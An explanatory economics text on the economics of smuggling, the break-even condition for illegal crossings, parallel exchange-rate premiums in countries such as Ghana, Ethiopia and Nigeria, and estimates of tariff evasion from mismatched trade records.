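# The economics of smuggling and black-market premiums as a model of leaking economic boundaries

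## When crossing a boundary illegally pays

Smuggling is moving goods or money across a boundary in breach of its rules. Economists treat it as a business with costs and risks. People smuggle when the difference in value between the two sides of the boundary is greater than the cost of hiding the crossing plus the losses from getting caught. The same calculation applies to tariff evasion and black markets in foreign currency.

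An economic boundary is any line at which a government taxes, limits or forbids trade. A tariff is a tax on imports. A quota caps the quantity that may enter, and a ban sets the cap at zero. A tax border lies between two places that tax the same good at different rates, as neighbouring American states do with cigarettes. Under a currency control, the government sets an official price for foreign money and decides who may buy it. Each of these maintains a difference between two prices that trade would otherwise reduce. If a good costs 100 abroad and 130 at home, traders will ship it home until the two prices nearly meet. A tariff of 30 stops them, because a legal importer must pay the whole difference to the state. The *price gap* is the difference in what the same good, or the same unit of money, is worth on the two sides. Someone who brings the good in without paying the tariff can keep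 that difference.

*Leakage* means goods or value that cross a boundary against its rules, either hidden or through customs under false papers. Bhagwati (1978) pointed out in *Illegal Transactions and Exchange Control* that tariffs and quotas reward both methods, but quotas tend to create wider price gaps. Tariffs above 100% were fairly rare in the developing countries of that study, while quotas more readily raised prices by that much. Currency controls could also create wide gaps. In 1966 a dollar on the black market cost 74% more than the official rate in India and 111% more in Egypt. Bans cause leakage too. *Is smuggling welfare-improving?*, by Metivier and Bouet, estimated that after Costa Rica banned Mexican avocados, smugglers brought in between 4,668 and 10,232 tonnes a year, or up to four times what local growers produced.

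The question of when smuggling pays also arises for economies of AI agents. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes these as linked digital markets where agents trade with one another, perhaps in their own currency and partly insulated from human markets. If something is worth more on one side of the boundary between agent and human markets, someone gains by moving it there.

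### The break-even condition

A smuggler buys one unit of a good outside the boundary at price L and spends k, the *concealment cost*, on hiding it. The smuggler bears this cost whether or not the crossing succeeds. For gold entering India, k covers methods such as turning the metal into paste or packing it into capsules that couriers carry inside their bodies, both mentioned in Open Magazine's *India's Illegal Gold Rush* (2026). With probability p, the *detection probability*, officers catch the crossing, and the smuggler loses the good and pays a fine F. Otherwise the smuggler sells the good at the inside price H.

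A risk-neutral smuggler is one who cares only about the average result over many crossings. For such a person, crossing pays when

(1 − p)H > L + k + pF

The left side is the average revenue from a crossing and the right side is the average outlay. Dividing through by 1 − p gives the inside price at which the smuggler just breaks even:

H* = (L + k + pF) / (1 − p)

Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, use the same expression for the cost of supplying illegal drugs, with the ordinary cost of production in place of L. They add that competition among suppliers pushes the price down to this cost, so suppliers on average earn no more than a normal return.

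Suppose the good costs 100 outside, hiding it costs 5, officers catch one crossing in ten and the fine is 50. Over a hundred crossings, the smuggler spends 10,500 on goods and hiding and 500 on fines, or 11,000 in total. Only the ninety successful crossings bring in revenue, so the break-even price is 11,000 divided by 90, or about 122.2.

The *break-even gap* is the smallest price gap at which illegal crossing pays on average. It equals the break-even price minus L, which is 22.2 in this case. If legal importers can bring in any quantity by paying the tariff, the inside price is 100 plus the tariff, so smuggling is profitable only if the tariff is above about 22%. If officers catch one crossing in five instead of one in ten, the break-even price rises to 143.75 and the tariff can reach almost 44% before smuggling pays.

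The Milanese jurist Cesare Beccaria worked out an early version of this condition in a 1764 essay, translated into Spanish as *Ensayo analítico sobre el contrabando* (2004). He asked how much of a cargo merchants must get past customs untaxed to recover their starting capital if they lose the rest. For goods of value u and a tax of t, the answer is u²/(u + t). If the tax equals the value of the goods, half the cargo is enough. This is the modern condition with k and F set to zero, since the share that must arrive, u/(u + t), equals 1 − p. Beccaria thought the result would help those setting tariffs judge how much smuggling to fear even after some seizures.

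### What each term does

The break-even gap of 22.2 consists of 5 for hiding the goods, 11.7 for goods that officers confiscate, and 5.6 for fines. Confiscation is the largest part even though the fine in the example is half the value of the goods. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time, except in the final row, where three of them double together.

| Case | Break-even price | Break-even gap | Gap as a share of L |
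|---|---|---|---|
| Base case: L = 100, k = 5, p = 0.1, F = 50 | 122.2 | 22.2 | 22% |
| Detection probability doubles to 0.2 | 143.75 | 43.75 | 44% |
| Fine doubles to 100 | 127.8 | 27.8 | 28% |
| Concealment cost doubles to 10 | 127.8 | 27.8 | 28% |
| Outside price doubles to 200 | 233.3 | 33.3 | 17% |
| Outside price, concealment cost and fine all double | 244.4 | 44.4 | 22% |

Doubling the probability of capture, p, raises the break-even price far more than doubling the fine, F, because a smuggler who is caught loses the goods and also pays the fine. The break-even price also rises faster as p grows, because fewer successful crossings remain to cover the losses. At p = 0.4 it is already 208. How a government should choose between raising p and raising F is a separate question, because catching smugglers costs much more than fining them.

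The terms depend on one another. In Becker, Murphy and Grossman's model, the detection probability p falls as suppliers spend more on avoiding the police. If spending another 5 on hiding would halve p in the base case, the smuggler should spend it, because the break-even price would drop from 122.2 to 118.4. A heavier fine makes such spending more worthwhile, so better concealment offsets part of the effect of any increase in F.

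Real values for p are hard to find. Bhagwati noted that one cannot work out the volume of smuggling from confiscations without knowing the risk of confiscation, and working out the risk likewise requires knowing the volume. Indian gold allows a rough guess because the World Gold Council, the industry's trade body, compiles figures for the smuggled tonnage. These fell from 156.1 tonnes in 2023 to 20.4 in 2025, according to Reuters' *India's gold tariff hike fuels smuggling revival, squeezes banks and refiners* (2026). Indian authorities seized 4,972 kilograms in the financial year 2023–24 and 647 in 2025–26, according to PTI's *CBIC Seizes over 247 kg Smuggled Gold during April-June* (2026). Seizures were therefore about 3% of the smuggled tonnage in both periods, although the calendar and financial years only partly overlap. Dey's *Gold seizures fall 76 per cent in two years* (2026) cites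 a lower official count from the annual report of the Directorate of Revenue Intelligence, the customs intelligence agency. That count would put the share nearer 1%.

p also changes when smuggling surges. The directorate seized 387 kilograms in the first half of the financial year 2026–27, more than in the whole year before, according to Free Press Journal's *Gold Seizures Rise After Three Years Of Decline* (2026). But smugglers brought in about 50 tonnes between July and September alone, so officers probably caught a smaller share of the gold than before, even though they seized more.

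A detection probability of 3% would make Beccaria's version of the calculation a poor guide to India. With no hiding costs or fines, a smuggler who escapes a 6% duty could lose more than 5% of the gold and still break even. Yet smuggling was slight at that duty, and rose sharply when the government raised it to 15% in May 2026. Including the 3% sales tax, smugglers escaped about 9% in tax before the rise and 18.45% after it. The full condition fits both facts only if concealment and expected fines together equal between 6% and 15% of the gold's value. That range is wide, and it includes every other cost and scruple that the condition omits. It is consistent with *Gold smuggling explodes Post duty hike 150 kg seized since May 13* (Fartode, 2026), which reports directorate officials as saying that smuggling stays largely under control at duties of around 9% or below and picks up at 15%.

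### Price gap, volume and total value

Whether smuggling breaks even depends on the price gap relative to the value of the goods at risk. It does not depend on the total value of everything inside the boundary or on the volume of trade, so a boundary around something more valuable need not leak more, although people often reason as though it must.

India's gold market makes it unusually easy to separate the effects of the price of gold, the gap in rupees between domestic and foreign prices, and that gap as a percentage. Between a duty cut in July 2024 and a duty increase in May 2026, the domestic price roughly doubled, from about 71,500 to 151,000 rupees per 10 grams, while the duty stayed at 6%. Smuggling stayed between 3 and 8 tonnes a quarter, according to Business Standard's *Customs duty hike takes the shine off organised gold trade; smuggling rises* (2026). Between 2013 and 2019, when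 gold cost less than 33,000 rupees per 10 grams but the duty was 10%, smuggling averaged about 34 tonnes a quarter. Smugglers responded to the gap as a percentage, since the gap in rupees was much larger in the later period, at roughly 8,500 per 10 grams against 3,000 at most in the earlier one.

This does not quite fit the simplest reading of the model. If concealment costs and fines were fixed sums, doubling the gold price would lower the break-even tariff, as the table shows, and smuggling should have grown. These costs may instead rise with the value of the cargo, as they would if couriers charged a percentage. The directorate's report gives a different reason, which is that more expensive gold ties up more capital, so a single seizure can seriously damage a syndicate. That would not deter a risk-neutral smuggler, since the gain on each successful bar doubles as well. The explanation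 works only if smugglers fear large losses or cannot easily borrow.

The condition determines whether a crossing pays, not how many people will make one or how much buyers will take. A busy legal trade doesn't imply a lot of smuggling either. In World Gold Council's *India gold market update* (2026), the correlation between the duty rate and smuggled imports from 2013 to 2026, leaving out the pandemic years, is 0.52. For legal imports it is −0.17, close to zero. Even 0.52 means that the duty rate accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in smuggling. Business Standard's analysis of 13 years of data associates each percentage point of duty with an extra 3 tonnes of smuggling a quarter. By that estimate, the nine-point rise of 2026 would have added 27 tonnes, but smuggling in July to September was about 47 tonnes higher than a year earlier, and legal imports, which had been steady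 until then, fell by 70%. A linear estimate based on past averages will be far off if most of the response comes as the gap passes the break-even point.

### What the condition leaves out

The calculation describes one crossing by one indifferent gambler, and real smuggling differs from it in at least five ways.

A smuggler needs suppliers, couriers and buyers before moving the first gold bar. Because of these fixed costs, a price gap slightly above break-even may attract no new smugglers, while an existing network will carry on. The World Gold Council interprets the long run of smuggling at a 10% duty as a sign that networks are hard to dismantle. But smuggling fell from 24 tonnes to 3 tonnes within one quarter of the 2024 duty cut, which suggests that networks depend heavily on the gap.

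Risk aversion raises the break-even gap, since a smuggler who dreads a large loss wants more than an average profit of zero.

Many people are too honest to smuggle, however much it pays, but perhaps fewer than are too honest to steal. Beccaria writes in *Of Crimes and Punishments* that the public does not lose respect for smugglers as it does for thieves, because people do not feel the state's loss as their own.

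Smugglers can lower their chance of being caught by bribing officers. *Smuggling and Border Enforcement* argues that where officers take bribes, stricter enforcement moves smugglers to the official crossings without reducing the total amount of smuggling.

Finally, smuggling lowers H, the price that attracts smugglers, because each untaxed bar adds to supply. In July to September 2026 the 15% duty should have made gold about $639 an ounce more expensive in India than abroad, but the difference was only about $596. Business Standard attributes the missing $43 to smuggled gold and old jewellery coming onto the market, since no legal importer can sell below cost for long. Bhagwati reports that the economists Timothy King, in Mexico, and Richard Cooper, in Indonesia, used the same method to detect smuggling and found that the shortfall widened as tariffs rose. A price gap measured after leakage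 has begun will therefore understate the tax that caused it.

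## Reading the pressure from a parallel exchange rate

Foreign currency is one of the few smuggled goods whose illegal price appears in newspapers. This price arises when a government sets the official price of a dollar below what buyers would pay. People then want more dollars than the central bank can supply, so it limits who may buy them and for what purpose. Buyers it turns away offer more elsewhere. Exporters, tourists and people with relatives working abroad prefer to sell their dollars at this higher price, and their trades set a *parallel exchange rate*.

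The *parallel premium* is the percentage by which this unofficial price exceeds the official one. If P is the parallel price of a dollar in local money and E is the official price, then

premium = 100(P − E) / E

If a dollar costs 100 at the bank and 150 on the street, the premium is 50%.

Most parallel markets are illegal, though governments often tolerate them because suppressing them is expensive. Some governments create a legal parallel market under a system known as a dual exchange rate. Importers and exporters of goods use the official rate, while people moving savings or investments across the border use a floating rate.

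### The premium as a gauge

The premium is a useful gauge of pressure because it is also the reward for leakage. In this example, an exporter who earns $1,000 receives 100,000 in local money by obeying the rules and 150,000 by selling the dollars on the street. If the cost of hiding, the risk of capture and the fine are proportionally the same as in the earlier smuggling example, selling on the street is more profitable at any premium above about 22%.

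The premium is a price and doesn't measure how much currency is traded. A police crackdown that frightens sellers away can raise the premium while reducing the amount traded. A low premium doesn't mean that there is little smuggling, either, because smugglers who can buy dollars legally have no reason to pay extra for them. Kiguel and O'Connell's *Parallel Exchange Rates in Developing Countries* (1995) gives the examples of Indonesia, Uruguay and the African countries that use the CFA franc, all of which let people move capital freely. These countries had tariffs, import limits and plenty of illegal trade, but their parallel currency markets stayed thin and their premiums were close to zero.

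Central banks can also keep the premium down for a while by selling foreign currency reserves. The pressure then shows up as falling reserves, so measuring it requires looking at both the premium and reserves.

### Why news moves the premium at once

The standard theory has two parts, one about the foreign currency people already hold and one about the currency that illegal trade adds over time. A made-up country shows how they fit together.

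Suppose a country's official price of a dollar is 100, and its residents hold $1 billion and 200 billion in local money. If they want half their wealth in dollars, the street price of a dollar must be 200, the only price at which their dollars are worth as much as their local money. Then a rumour spreads that the government will devalue the currency by raising the official price of a dollar. Residents now want 60% of their wealth in dollars, but they still have only $1 billion between them. The street price rises to 300, where that $1 billion makes up 60% of their wealth. The premium over the official price has risen from 100% to 200%, although no additional dollars have crossed the border.

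The higher premium then makes it more profitable for exporters to smuggle goods out or declare false values on their invoices, and they sell the hidden earnings on the street. If this adds $500 million to private holdings, the street price falls back to 200, even though people still want 60% of their wealth in dollars. But if the government doubles the local money supply to 400 billion by printing money in the meantime, the price goes to 400 instead.

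A sudden spike in the premium is better evidence of fear than of leakage that has already happened, but a premium that stays high for years gives traders a lasting reason to leave the official market. In Kiguel and O'Connell's account, recorded exports fell between 1970 and 1985 from 23.9% to 11.6% of national income in Ghana, and from 28.4% to 15.6% in Tanzania. Some of that trade stopped, while some continued unrecorded. They also cite the economist Steven Kamin's study of forty large devaluations. Official exports fell before the devaluations as the premium rose, then recovered surprisingly fast once it dropped, which suggests that many of the goods had been leaving the country all along.

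Trade taxes make the premium harder to read as a measure of leakage, because export taxes and import tariffs both encourage smuggling but move the premium in opposite directions. Raising an export tax pushes more exporters into smuggling, which brings more dollars to the black market and lowers the premium in the long run. Raising an import tariff also encourages smuggling, but those smugglers need dollars to pay their suppliers, so the premium rises.

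### What drives it

Money growth is the basic long-run cause of the premium, because it increases the supply of local currency but not of foreign currency. Governments often print this money to cover a budget deficit. Countries with larger deficits tend to have higher premiums, but a higher premium can also widen the deficit. In Ghana in the early 1980s, smugglers took most of the cocoa crop to Côte d'Ivoire, and the government's revenue collapsed.

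Inflation adds to the pressure if the official rate does not keep up. Prices and wages at home rise while the official price of a dollar stays the same, so imports become cheap for anyone who can buy dollars at that price, and exporters earn too little to cover their costs. Economists call such a currency overvalued. Kiguel and O'Connell report that premiums rose with overvaluation in both the short and the long run.

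The premium moves most sharply when people expect a devaluation. Tanzania's premium reached nearly 800% before the devaluation of April 1986, which people had expected for some time. By then two programmes with the International Monetary Fund had failed and President Nyerere had resigned.

Capital controls make a parallel exchange rate possible because they stop people from buying foreign assets at the official price, which moves that demand to the parallel market. Kiguel and O'Connell found no country that controlled only payments for trade, and they doubt that any country could do so. People who may legally hold dollars as savings can easily spend them on imports.

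### Eight countries and their premiums

Kiguel and O'Connell summarised a World Bank study of Argentina, Ghana, Mexico, Sudan, Tanzania, Turkey, Venezuela and Zambia, and also collected premiums for a wider group of countries. The table gives a selection, rounded to the nearest percent. The figures are for the end of each year, so they miss any peaks in between.

| Country | Median, 1970–79 | Median, 1980–89 | Highest, 1970–89 |
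|---|---|---|---|
| Ghana | 66 | 142 | 4,264 |
| Tanzania | 96 | 214 | 809 |
| Zambia | 103 | 41 | 362 |
| Sudan | 85 | 79 | 344 |
| Venezuela | 0 | 75 | 213 |
| Mexico | 0 | 18 | 66 |
| Turkey | 9 | 8 | 53 |
| Colombia | 4 | 13 | 28 |
| Belgium | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Tanzania's median premium of 214% in the 1980s means a street dollar typically cost more than three times the official price. When Ghana's premium peaked, a street dollar cost almost 44 times the official price. By then hardly anyone could buy dollars at the official price, and it had almost no influence on shop prices.

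Countries with high premiums also grew more slowly. Kiguel and O'Connell cite Robert Barro and Jong-Wha Lee, who associated a 10% premium with annual growth almost half a percentage point lower. This is a correlation across countries, and a high premium usually comes with inflation, large deficits and rationed imports, any of which could slow growth by itself. The estimate also becomes implausible if extended linearly, since it would imply that Tanzania's median premium lowered its annual growth by about ten percentage points.

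### Why devaluation alone does not last

Devaluing immediately lowers the premium, but it changes only E, the official price, in the formula. If the street price is 200 and the government moves the official price from 100 to 150, the premium drops from 100% to 33%. If the government then keeps printing money until the street price reaches 300, the premium returns to 100%.

Sudan went through this cycle four times in the 1980s. Each large devaluation cut the premium, which then climbed past 100% again before the next one. Venezuela nearly halved its premium with a devaluation in 1984, but the premium then rose until another devaluation late in 1986. Kiguel and O'Connell conclude that a single devaluation has virtually no long-run effect, and that without other changes its effect often fades within three months. Turkey and Ghana, which both cut their deficits and then kept adjusting the official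 rate, did achieve lasting reductions. Ghana also received much new foreign aid, which makes it harder to know how much the reforms achieved by themselves.

Unification goes further and replaces the different rates with a single one. Full unification covers all transactions with other countries. Partial unification covers only trade and similar payments, and leaves a parallel market for savings and investment. In practice, the new rate usually ends up close to the old parallel rate. If it were set anywhere else, people who knew that unification was coming could profit instantly by buying or selling dollars the day before.

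Argentina, Mexico and Venezuela unified their official and parallel exchange rates quickly, in the middle of crises. Ghana took years, and its premium fell from more than 2,000% at the start of 1983 to 24% in April 1988. Tanzania began in 1984 by letting importers bring in goods with their own foreign currency without saying where they got it. By 1986 these goods made up a third of all imports. Between 1983 and 1987 customs revenue rose by 4.5% of national income, even though many of these importers probably understated the value of their goods. Unification failed in Sudan and Zambia, and twice in Argentina, mostly because governments kept policies that pushed the street price of foreign currency up again. In one of Zambia's two attempts, a fall in what its exports could buy abroad also contributed.

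Kiguel and O'Connell suspect that governments tolerate high premiums for so long, despite the damage, because people who can buy dollars at the official price defend the system. They estimate that Venezuela's public sector gave up an average of 20.5% of national income a year over four years by selling dollars too cheaply. They get that figure by treating the street price as the true value of a dollar. If the true value was only 60% of the street price, the loss drops to 4.7%, which is still a large transfer to the holders of import permits.

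### Dual rates as a temporary buffer

A dual rate can be reasonable in an emergency. Suppose investors panic and try to move their money abroad. Under a single fixed rate, the central bank has to sell them its reserves. If it lets the currency float, import prices jump. A dual rate sends these investors to a separate financial market, where the parallel price of foreign currency rises while reserves and import prices stay fairly stable. This gives the government time to work out whether the shock will pass.

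Mexico's experience in 1982 gives this some support. The parallel rate overshot its later level when the dual system began, and the government devalued the official rate by much less four months afterwards. Belgium ran a dual system from 1957 to 1990 with an average premium of about 2% and no major distortions, although Kiguel and O'Connell could not tell whether a single rate would have worked any worse.

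The protection from a dual exchange rate works best for the first six to nine months, by one estimate, and then weakens as people find ways to move money between the two markets. Capital flight from Mexico was larger after the dual system began than before. In 1983 Venezuela planned a three-year transition with a total devaluation of 39.5%, but the transition took six years and the devaluation exceeded 700%. A dual rate is probably worth considering for a short shock in a country whose budget is in order. Governments with large deficits are the most tempted to use one, but they are also the least likely to keep it temporary.

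### Why some premiums survive reform

Four African countries have more recently made large changes to their exchange rates. In *Potential Drivers of Post-Reform Parallel Market Premium* (2025), Gurhy, Lee and Garimella of the International Monetary Fund compared the premiums six months after each change. Egypt's was 0.2% and Nigeria's 0.3%, but Ethiopia's was 12.4% and Angola's 48%. Angola's was still 15% after 34 months.

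Ethiopia's premium had passed 100% by November 2023, when the central bank was running out of foreign currency. The government let the market set the official rate in July 2024, and by early September the premium was close to zero. It rose to about 16% in late October, fell below 10% for the rest of the year, and reached about 17% by early May 2025.

Gurhy and colleagues suggest three reasons why a premium may persist. The first is that some restrictions on ordinary payments remain, such as Ethiopia's limits on currency for travel and a 2.5% commission to the central bank. This is probably the least important reason, since Nigeria kept five such restrictions and its premium still almost vanished.

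Capital controls fit the pattern much better. Angola and Ethiopia regulated 70–80% of the types of capital transaction that the Fund tracks, against 10–20% in Egypt and Nigeria. This agrees with the older evidence from Indonesia and Uruguay. Low interest rates add to the effect, because inflation erodes savers' deposits and gives them a reason to hold dollars. Gurhy and colleagues tried to measure this by comparing the return on American government debt with that on local savings, and found that dollars had the advantage in Ethiopia in all five post-reform months for which they had data. Their formula exaggerates that advantage. It subtracts each country's inflation from its own interest rate, then adds the local currency's depreciation, which already largely reflects the difference in inflation. If both returns are compared in birr, the Ethiopian currency, inflation cancels out.

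The remaining reason is a weak financial system. Ethiopian importers often pay months after ordering and can't insure against a fall in the birr before then, so some buy dollars on the parallel market. One state-owned bank holds about half of all bank assets and has little incentive to compete for exporters' dollars. Four countries are too few to show how much each factor contributes. Angola also adjusted its official rate by less at the start, which alone would have left a larger gap.

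### Ethiopia and Nigeria in late 2026

Ethiopia's premium has lasted, as Gurhy and colleagues expected. UNDP's *Ethiopia*, a quarterly economic profile, puts the bank rate at about 151 birr per dollar in January 2026 and the street rate above 180, a premium of at least 19%. But allAfrica's *Ethiopia's Birr Hits Record Low Despite Billions Spent to Support Currency* (2026) reports that the birr reached nearly 162 per dollar in August, a loss of 3.2% since the start of the year. That implies an official rate of about 157 in January, which would lower the premium to around 15%.

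The problem of choosing E came up again in November. The central bank's auction on 24 November averaged 160.73 birr per dollar. The next day one commercial bank, Bunna, quoted 165.69 for cash (Ncube, 2026, *Bunna Bank Quotes Dollars 3.1% Above Auction*). A street price of, say, 190 would be 18% above the auction rate but less than 15% above Bunna's.

Other signs suggest that the pressure in Ethiopia persists. The central bank had spent about $2.2 billion supporting the birr by August. At the November auction, banks bid for $160.76 million when $140 million was on offer (Capital Newspaper, *Birr weakens further as NBE’s $140m forex auction draws $160.76m in bids*, 2026). Some excess is normal, since low bidders hope for a bargain. The commercial banks' $1.4 billion foreign-exchange backlog is stronger evidence, because it equals ten auctions of that size (Capital Newspaper, *Ethiopia’s Commercial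 Banks carry $1.4 billion FX backlog amid liquidity constraints*, 2026). Money growth is also fast, and inflation was 14.9% in September (Ncube, *Ethiopia's Central Bank Fights an Oil Shock*, 2026).

Nigeria's premium has also returned, though it is much smaller. It reached 5.4% in August 2026, when the naira rose at the official rate but fell on the street (Obienyi, 2026, *Naira gains officially, loses ground on black market as gap hits 5.4%*). By 12 November it was about 6.4% (Diarra, 2026, *Naira Gap Widens Before Nigeria's Vote*). On 18 November the payments firm Verto put the dollar at 1,475 naira on the street and 1,377 officially, a premium of 7.1%. Verto blamed year-end demand, the coming election and a sharp drop in the supply of dollars (EconoTimes, 2026, *Naira Slides 6.5% in Parallel Market as Nigeria’s Dollar Inflows Sink*).

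Differences of a percentage point or two between reported premiums mean little. For the start of November, prices in Adegbesan's *Nigeria* (2026) give a premium of 2.3%, while EconoTimes' *Nigeria’s Naira Trades at N1,410 to N1,430 as FX Premium Widens* (2026) cites a figure of 4.53% from the newspaper BusinessDay. Street dealers have no common price list, and each newspaper asks different dealers. Changes in the premium are therefore easier to track by following a single source.

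Much of the pressure in Nigeria now falls on the official rate. In the week to 20 November, the official price of a dollar rose from 1,360 to 1,394 naira, even though the central bank reportedly sold $1.30 billion, according to allAfrica's *Nigeria* (2026). Analysts attributed the demand mainly to foreign investors, who can buy dollars legally. If the street price had stayed at 1,475, that rise alone would have cut the premium to 5.8%, and the pressure would have seemed to be easing. The official price was still 1,391 on 3 December, and the central bank called the naira's weakening seasonal, according to The Rio Times' *Nigeria’s Naira Weakens to 1,391 per Dollar* (2026).

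## Measuring tariff evasion by comparing two countries' trade records

A price gap or a parallel premium measures the reward for leakage, but not how much has leaked. For goods that pass through customs, economists can often estimate the amount, because the exporting country records each shipment leaving and the importing country records it arriving. An importer can reduce the tariff by lying about the shipment on arrival, but usually gains nothing from a lie at departure. Suppose one country records $10 million of cameras leaving for another, which records only $7 million arriving. Evasion could explain the missing $3 million.

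An importer can evade the tariff on cameras by *misinvoicing*, which means declaring a false price, quantity or product type for goods that pass through customs openly. The importer might declare each camera at 70% of its price, or declare three in ten as a product with a lower tariff. Bhagwati suggested in 1964 that smuggling could explain differences between two countries' trade records. But records also differ for innocent reasons, so a single gap is weak evidence of evasion. Comparing many products to see whether the gap grows with the tax is more informative.

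### From two records to a slope

Customs services classify goods with the Harmonized System, an international list of product codes. Six-digit codes are comparable across countries, and four-digit headings group similar products, such as seats and parts of seats. Researchers match exports and imports code by code and calculate the *evasion gap* for each product k:

gap_k = ln(recorded exports_k) − ln(recorded imports_k)

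For the cameras this is ln(10/7), or about 0.36. Because of the logarithms, the gap depends on the ratio of the two records and not on the size of the trade. The next step is to fit a line across all the products:

gap_k = α + β × tax_k + e_k

The slope β is how much the gap increases for each unit increase in the tax rate, α is the gap when the tax is zero, and e_k is the part of product k's gap that the line does not explain.

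The two records can differ even when everyone is honest. Import values may include freight and insurance, goods that leave in December may arrive in January, and two customs officers may put the same item under different codes. For auto parts, the US International Trade Commission found that exporting countries recorded 5% more on average than the United States did. Errors that affect all products equally change α but not β, and errors that vary at random from product to product make β less precise. Only errors that are systematically larger or smaller for highly taxed products bias β. Interpreting β as evasion therefore requires assuming that innocent discrepancies are unrelated to the tax rate and that the importing country's tax does not distort the exporter's record.

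Because α combines innocent errors with evasion, the method estimates how much evasion changes with the tax but not total evasion.

### Hong Kong's exports and China's imports

Fisman and Wei (2003), in *Tax Rates and Tax Evasion*, applied this method to goods that Hong Kong exported to China in 1998, a year when China's tariff schedule did not change. They defined the tax rate as the tariff plus China's value-added tax, because an importer who understates the value of goods avoids some of both. This rate averaged 36% and ranged from 13% to 104%.

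Hong Kong also forwards goods to China from elsewhere, especially Taiwan, whose government did not allow direct trade with China. Chinese customs should have recorded these goods under their country of origin but sometimes recorded them as Hong Kong's. This inflated China's figures for imports from Hong Kong so much that the average evasion gap was slightly negative, as if more goods had arrived than had left. Fisman and Wei argue that these errors should not bias the slope. The same tax applied wherever the goods came from, so importers gained nothing from a misrecorded origin, and the errors should not vary with the tax rate. As a precaution, the main analysis leaves out products that Hong Kong almost exclusively forwarded from elsewhere.

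Across the remaining 1,663 products, the slope was 2.93, with a standard error of 0.74. Each extra percentage point of tax raised the ratio of recorded exports to recorded imports by about 3%. Tax rates explain only 2% of the variation in the gap, so the slope describes a tendency across many products but poorly predicts the gap for any one of them.

Highly taxed products may differ from others in ways that also affect the records, so Fisman and Wei compared each product with itself between 1997 and 1998, when taxes fell by an average of 5.6 percentage points. The slope was 1.71, with a standard error of 0.85. This is about 40% lower than the earlier estimate, though they call it marginally smaller. The estimate is also rough because China cut its tariffs partway through 1997, and importers who knew the cut was coming may have delayed their shipments.

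The slope of 3 is also an average that includes many imports with no tariff to evade. For the average product, 80% of imports by value were legally exempt. Fisman and Wei estimate a slope of close to 1 for a fully exempt product and nearly 17 for one with no exemptions, though the figure of 17 is uncertain because few products had so few exemptions.

The method also misses some smuggling. Fisman and Wei noted in the first version of their paper, from 2001, that goods smuggled past both customs services appear in neither country's records.

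### What the 3% is a percentage of

The 3% increase in evasion that Fisman and Wei report is a change in the ratio between the two records. If the true value of trade stays the same, declared imports fall by about 3%. The undeclared amount grows by a different percentage, which depends on how large it already is.

Suppose importers declare $90 million of goods out of a true $100 million. Raising the tax by one percentage point lowers the declared amount by 3%, to about $87.3 million. The undeclared amount grows from $10 million to $12.7 million, an increase of 27%. If they had declared only $60 million, the same 3% drop would raise the undeclared amount from $40 million to $41.8 million, an increase of 4.5%.

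These percentages compound over larger tax changes. With a slope of 3 and true trade held fixed, declared imports are proportional to e^(−3t), where t is the tax rate as a fraction. Raising the tax from 30% to 40% cuts declared imports by about 26%, because e^(−0.3) is about 0.741. In the table, declared imports are indexed to 100 at a tax of 30%.

| Tax rate | Declared imports | Tax revenue |
|---|---|---|
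| 10% | 182.2 | 18.2 |
| 20% | 135.0 | 27.0 |
| 30% | 100.0 | 30.0 |
| 33.3% | 90.5 | 30.2 |
| 40% | 74.1 | 29.6 |
| 60% | 40.7 | 24.4 |

Revenue is proportional to t × e^(−3t), which peaks at a tax rate of t = 1/3, or at 1/β for a general slope β. Because China's average tax was 36%, already above this peak, Fisman and Wei concluded that a further increase would probably reduce revenue.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than the calculation suggests. Revenue is almost flat near the peak, and the peak's position depends heavily on the slope, β. The 95% confidence interval for β runs from about 1.5 to 4.4, which puts the peak at a tax rate between 23% and 68%. The slope of 1.71 from the comparison over time puts it at 58%. The formula also assumes that every declared import pays the full tax, which the exemptions contradict. On the other hand, a higher tax also discourages honest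 trade, which would move the peak to a lower tax rate.

### High rates and false labels

Evasion rose unevenly with the tax. When Fisman and Wei let the slope vary, they found no clear effect at tax rates below 34%, a slope of 6.3 between 34% and 42%, and a slope of 3.1 above 42%. The break-even condition predicts a threshold of this kind, but its location is imprecise because the standard errors for the slopes below 42% are all around 3 or 4.

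Some importers avoided high taxes by declaring their goods as a similar product with a lower rate. In 1998 China taxed most milling machines at 35% or 37%, but numerically controlled ones at only 26.7%. Furniture offers a test of this practice because China made furniture taxes uniform in 1997. In 1996 the highest and lowest tax rates within a four-digit furniture heading were 20 percentage points apart on average, and the evasion gap was 64% higher for the products with the highest rates. Once the rates were uniform, the difference in the evasion gap shrank to about 3%.

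To look for relabelling across all products, Fisman and Wei added the average tax on other products under the same four-digit heading to the regression. The slope on a product's own tax rose to 6.07, and the slope on the other products' average tax was −3.16. At a given tax rate, more of a product went missing from the import records when importers could pass it off as a similar product with a lower tax.

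They repeated the analysis with physical quantities instead of values. The two slopes were 8.37 and −7.93, which almost cancel out if all the taxes under a heading rise together. Importers therefore seem to have declared roughly the right total quantity but put some of it under the wrong name. They also understated prices, though the evidence for that is more limited.

### Why later estimates differ

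Javorcik and Narciso (2008) found that evasion rises more with tariffs for differentiated products, which vary in design and quality and have no standard price. A customs officer can check a declared price for copper against the market price, but cannot easily do so for a handbag. The detection probability in the break-even condition is therefore lower for differentiated products.

Mishra, Subramanian and Topalova (2007), in *Policies, Enforcement, and Customs Evasion*, found that evasion also rose with tariffs in India, which cut its tariffs sharply in the 1990s, and that it rose faster for differentiated products. Evasion did not become less responsive to tariffs over the decade, so India's customs administration had probably not improved, though it may still have been more effective than China's.

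Evasion also responds less to tariffs in countries with better institutions, according to *Determinants and Pervasiveness of the Evasion*, and the rule of law seems especially important. In poor countries, it is not uncommon for evasion to rise by 1% for each percentage point of tariff, which is a third of Fisman and Wei's estimate for China. China's high tax rates in 1998 may account for some of the difference, since evasion there responded mostly at rates above 34%.

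However, Jean and Mitaritonna (2018), in *Institutions and Customs Duty Evasion*, found that the response of evasion to tariffs weakens as tariffs rise and eventually turns negative. One explanation is that customs officers inspect highly taxed goods more often, or expect their superiors to check them. This result could be consistent with the evidence of a threshold if evasion is unprofitable at low rates, grows quickly at higher ones, and then levels off as inspectors concentrate on the most valuable targets. Fisman and Wei's slopes also fall at the highest tariffs.

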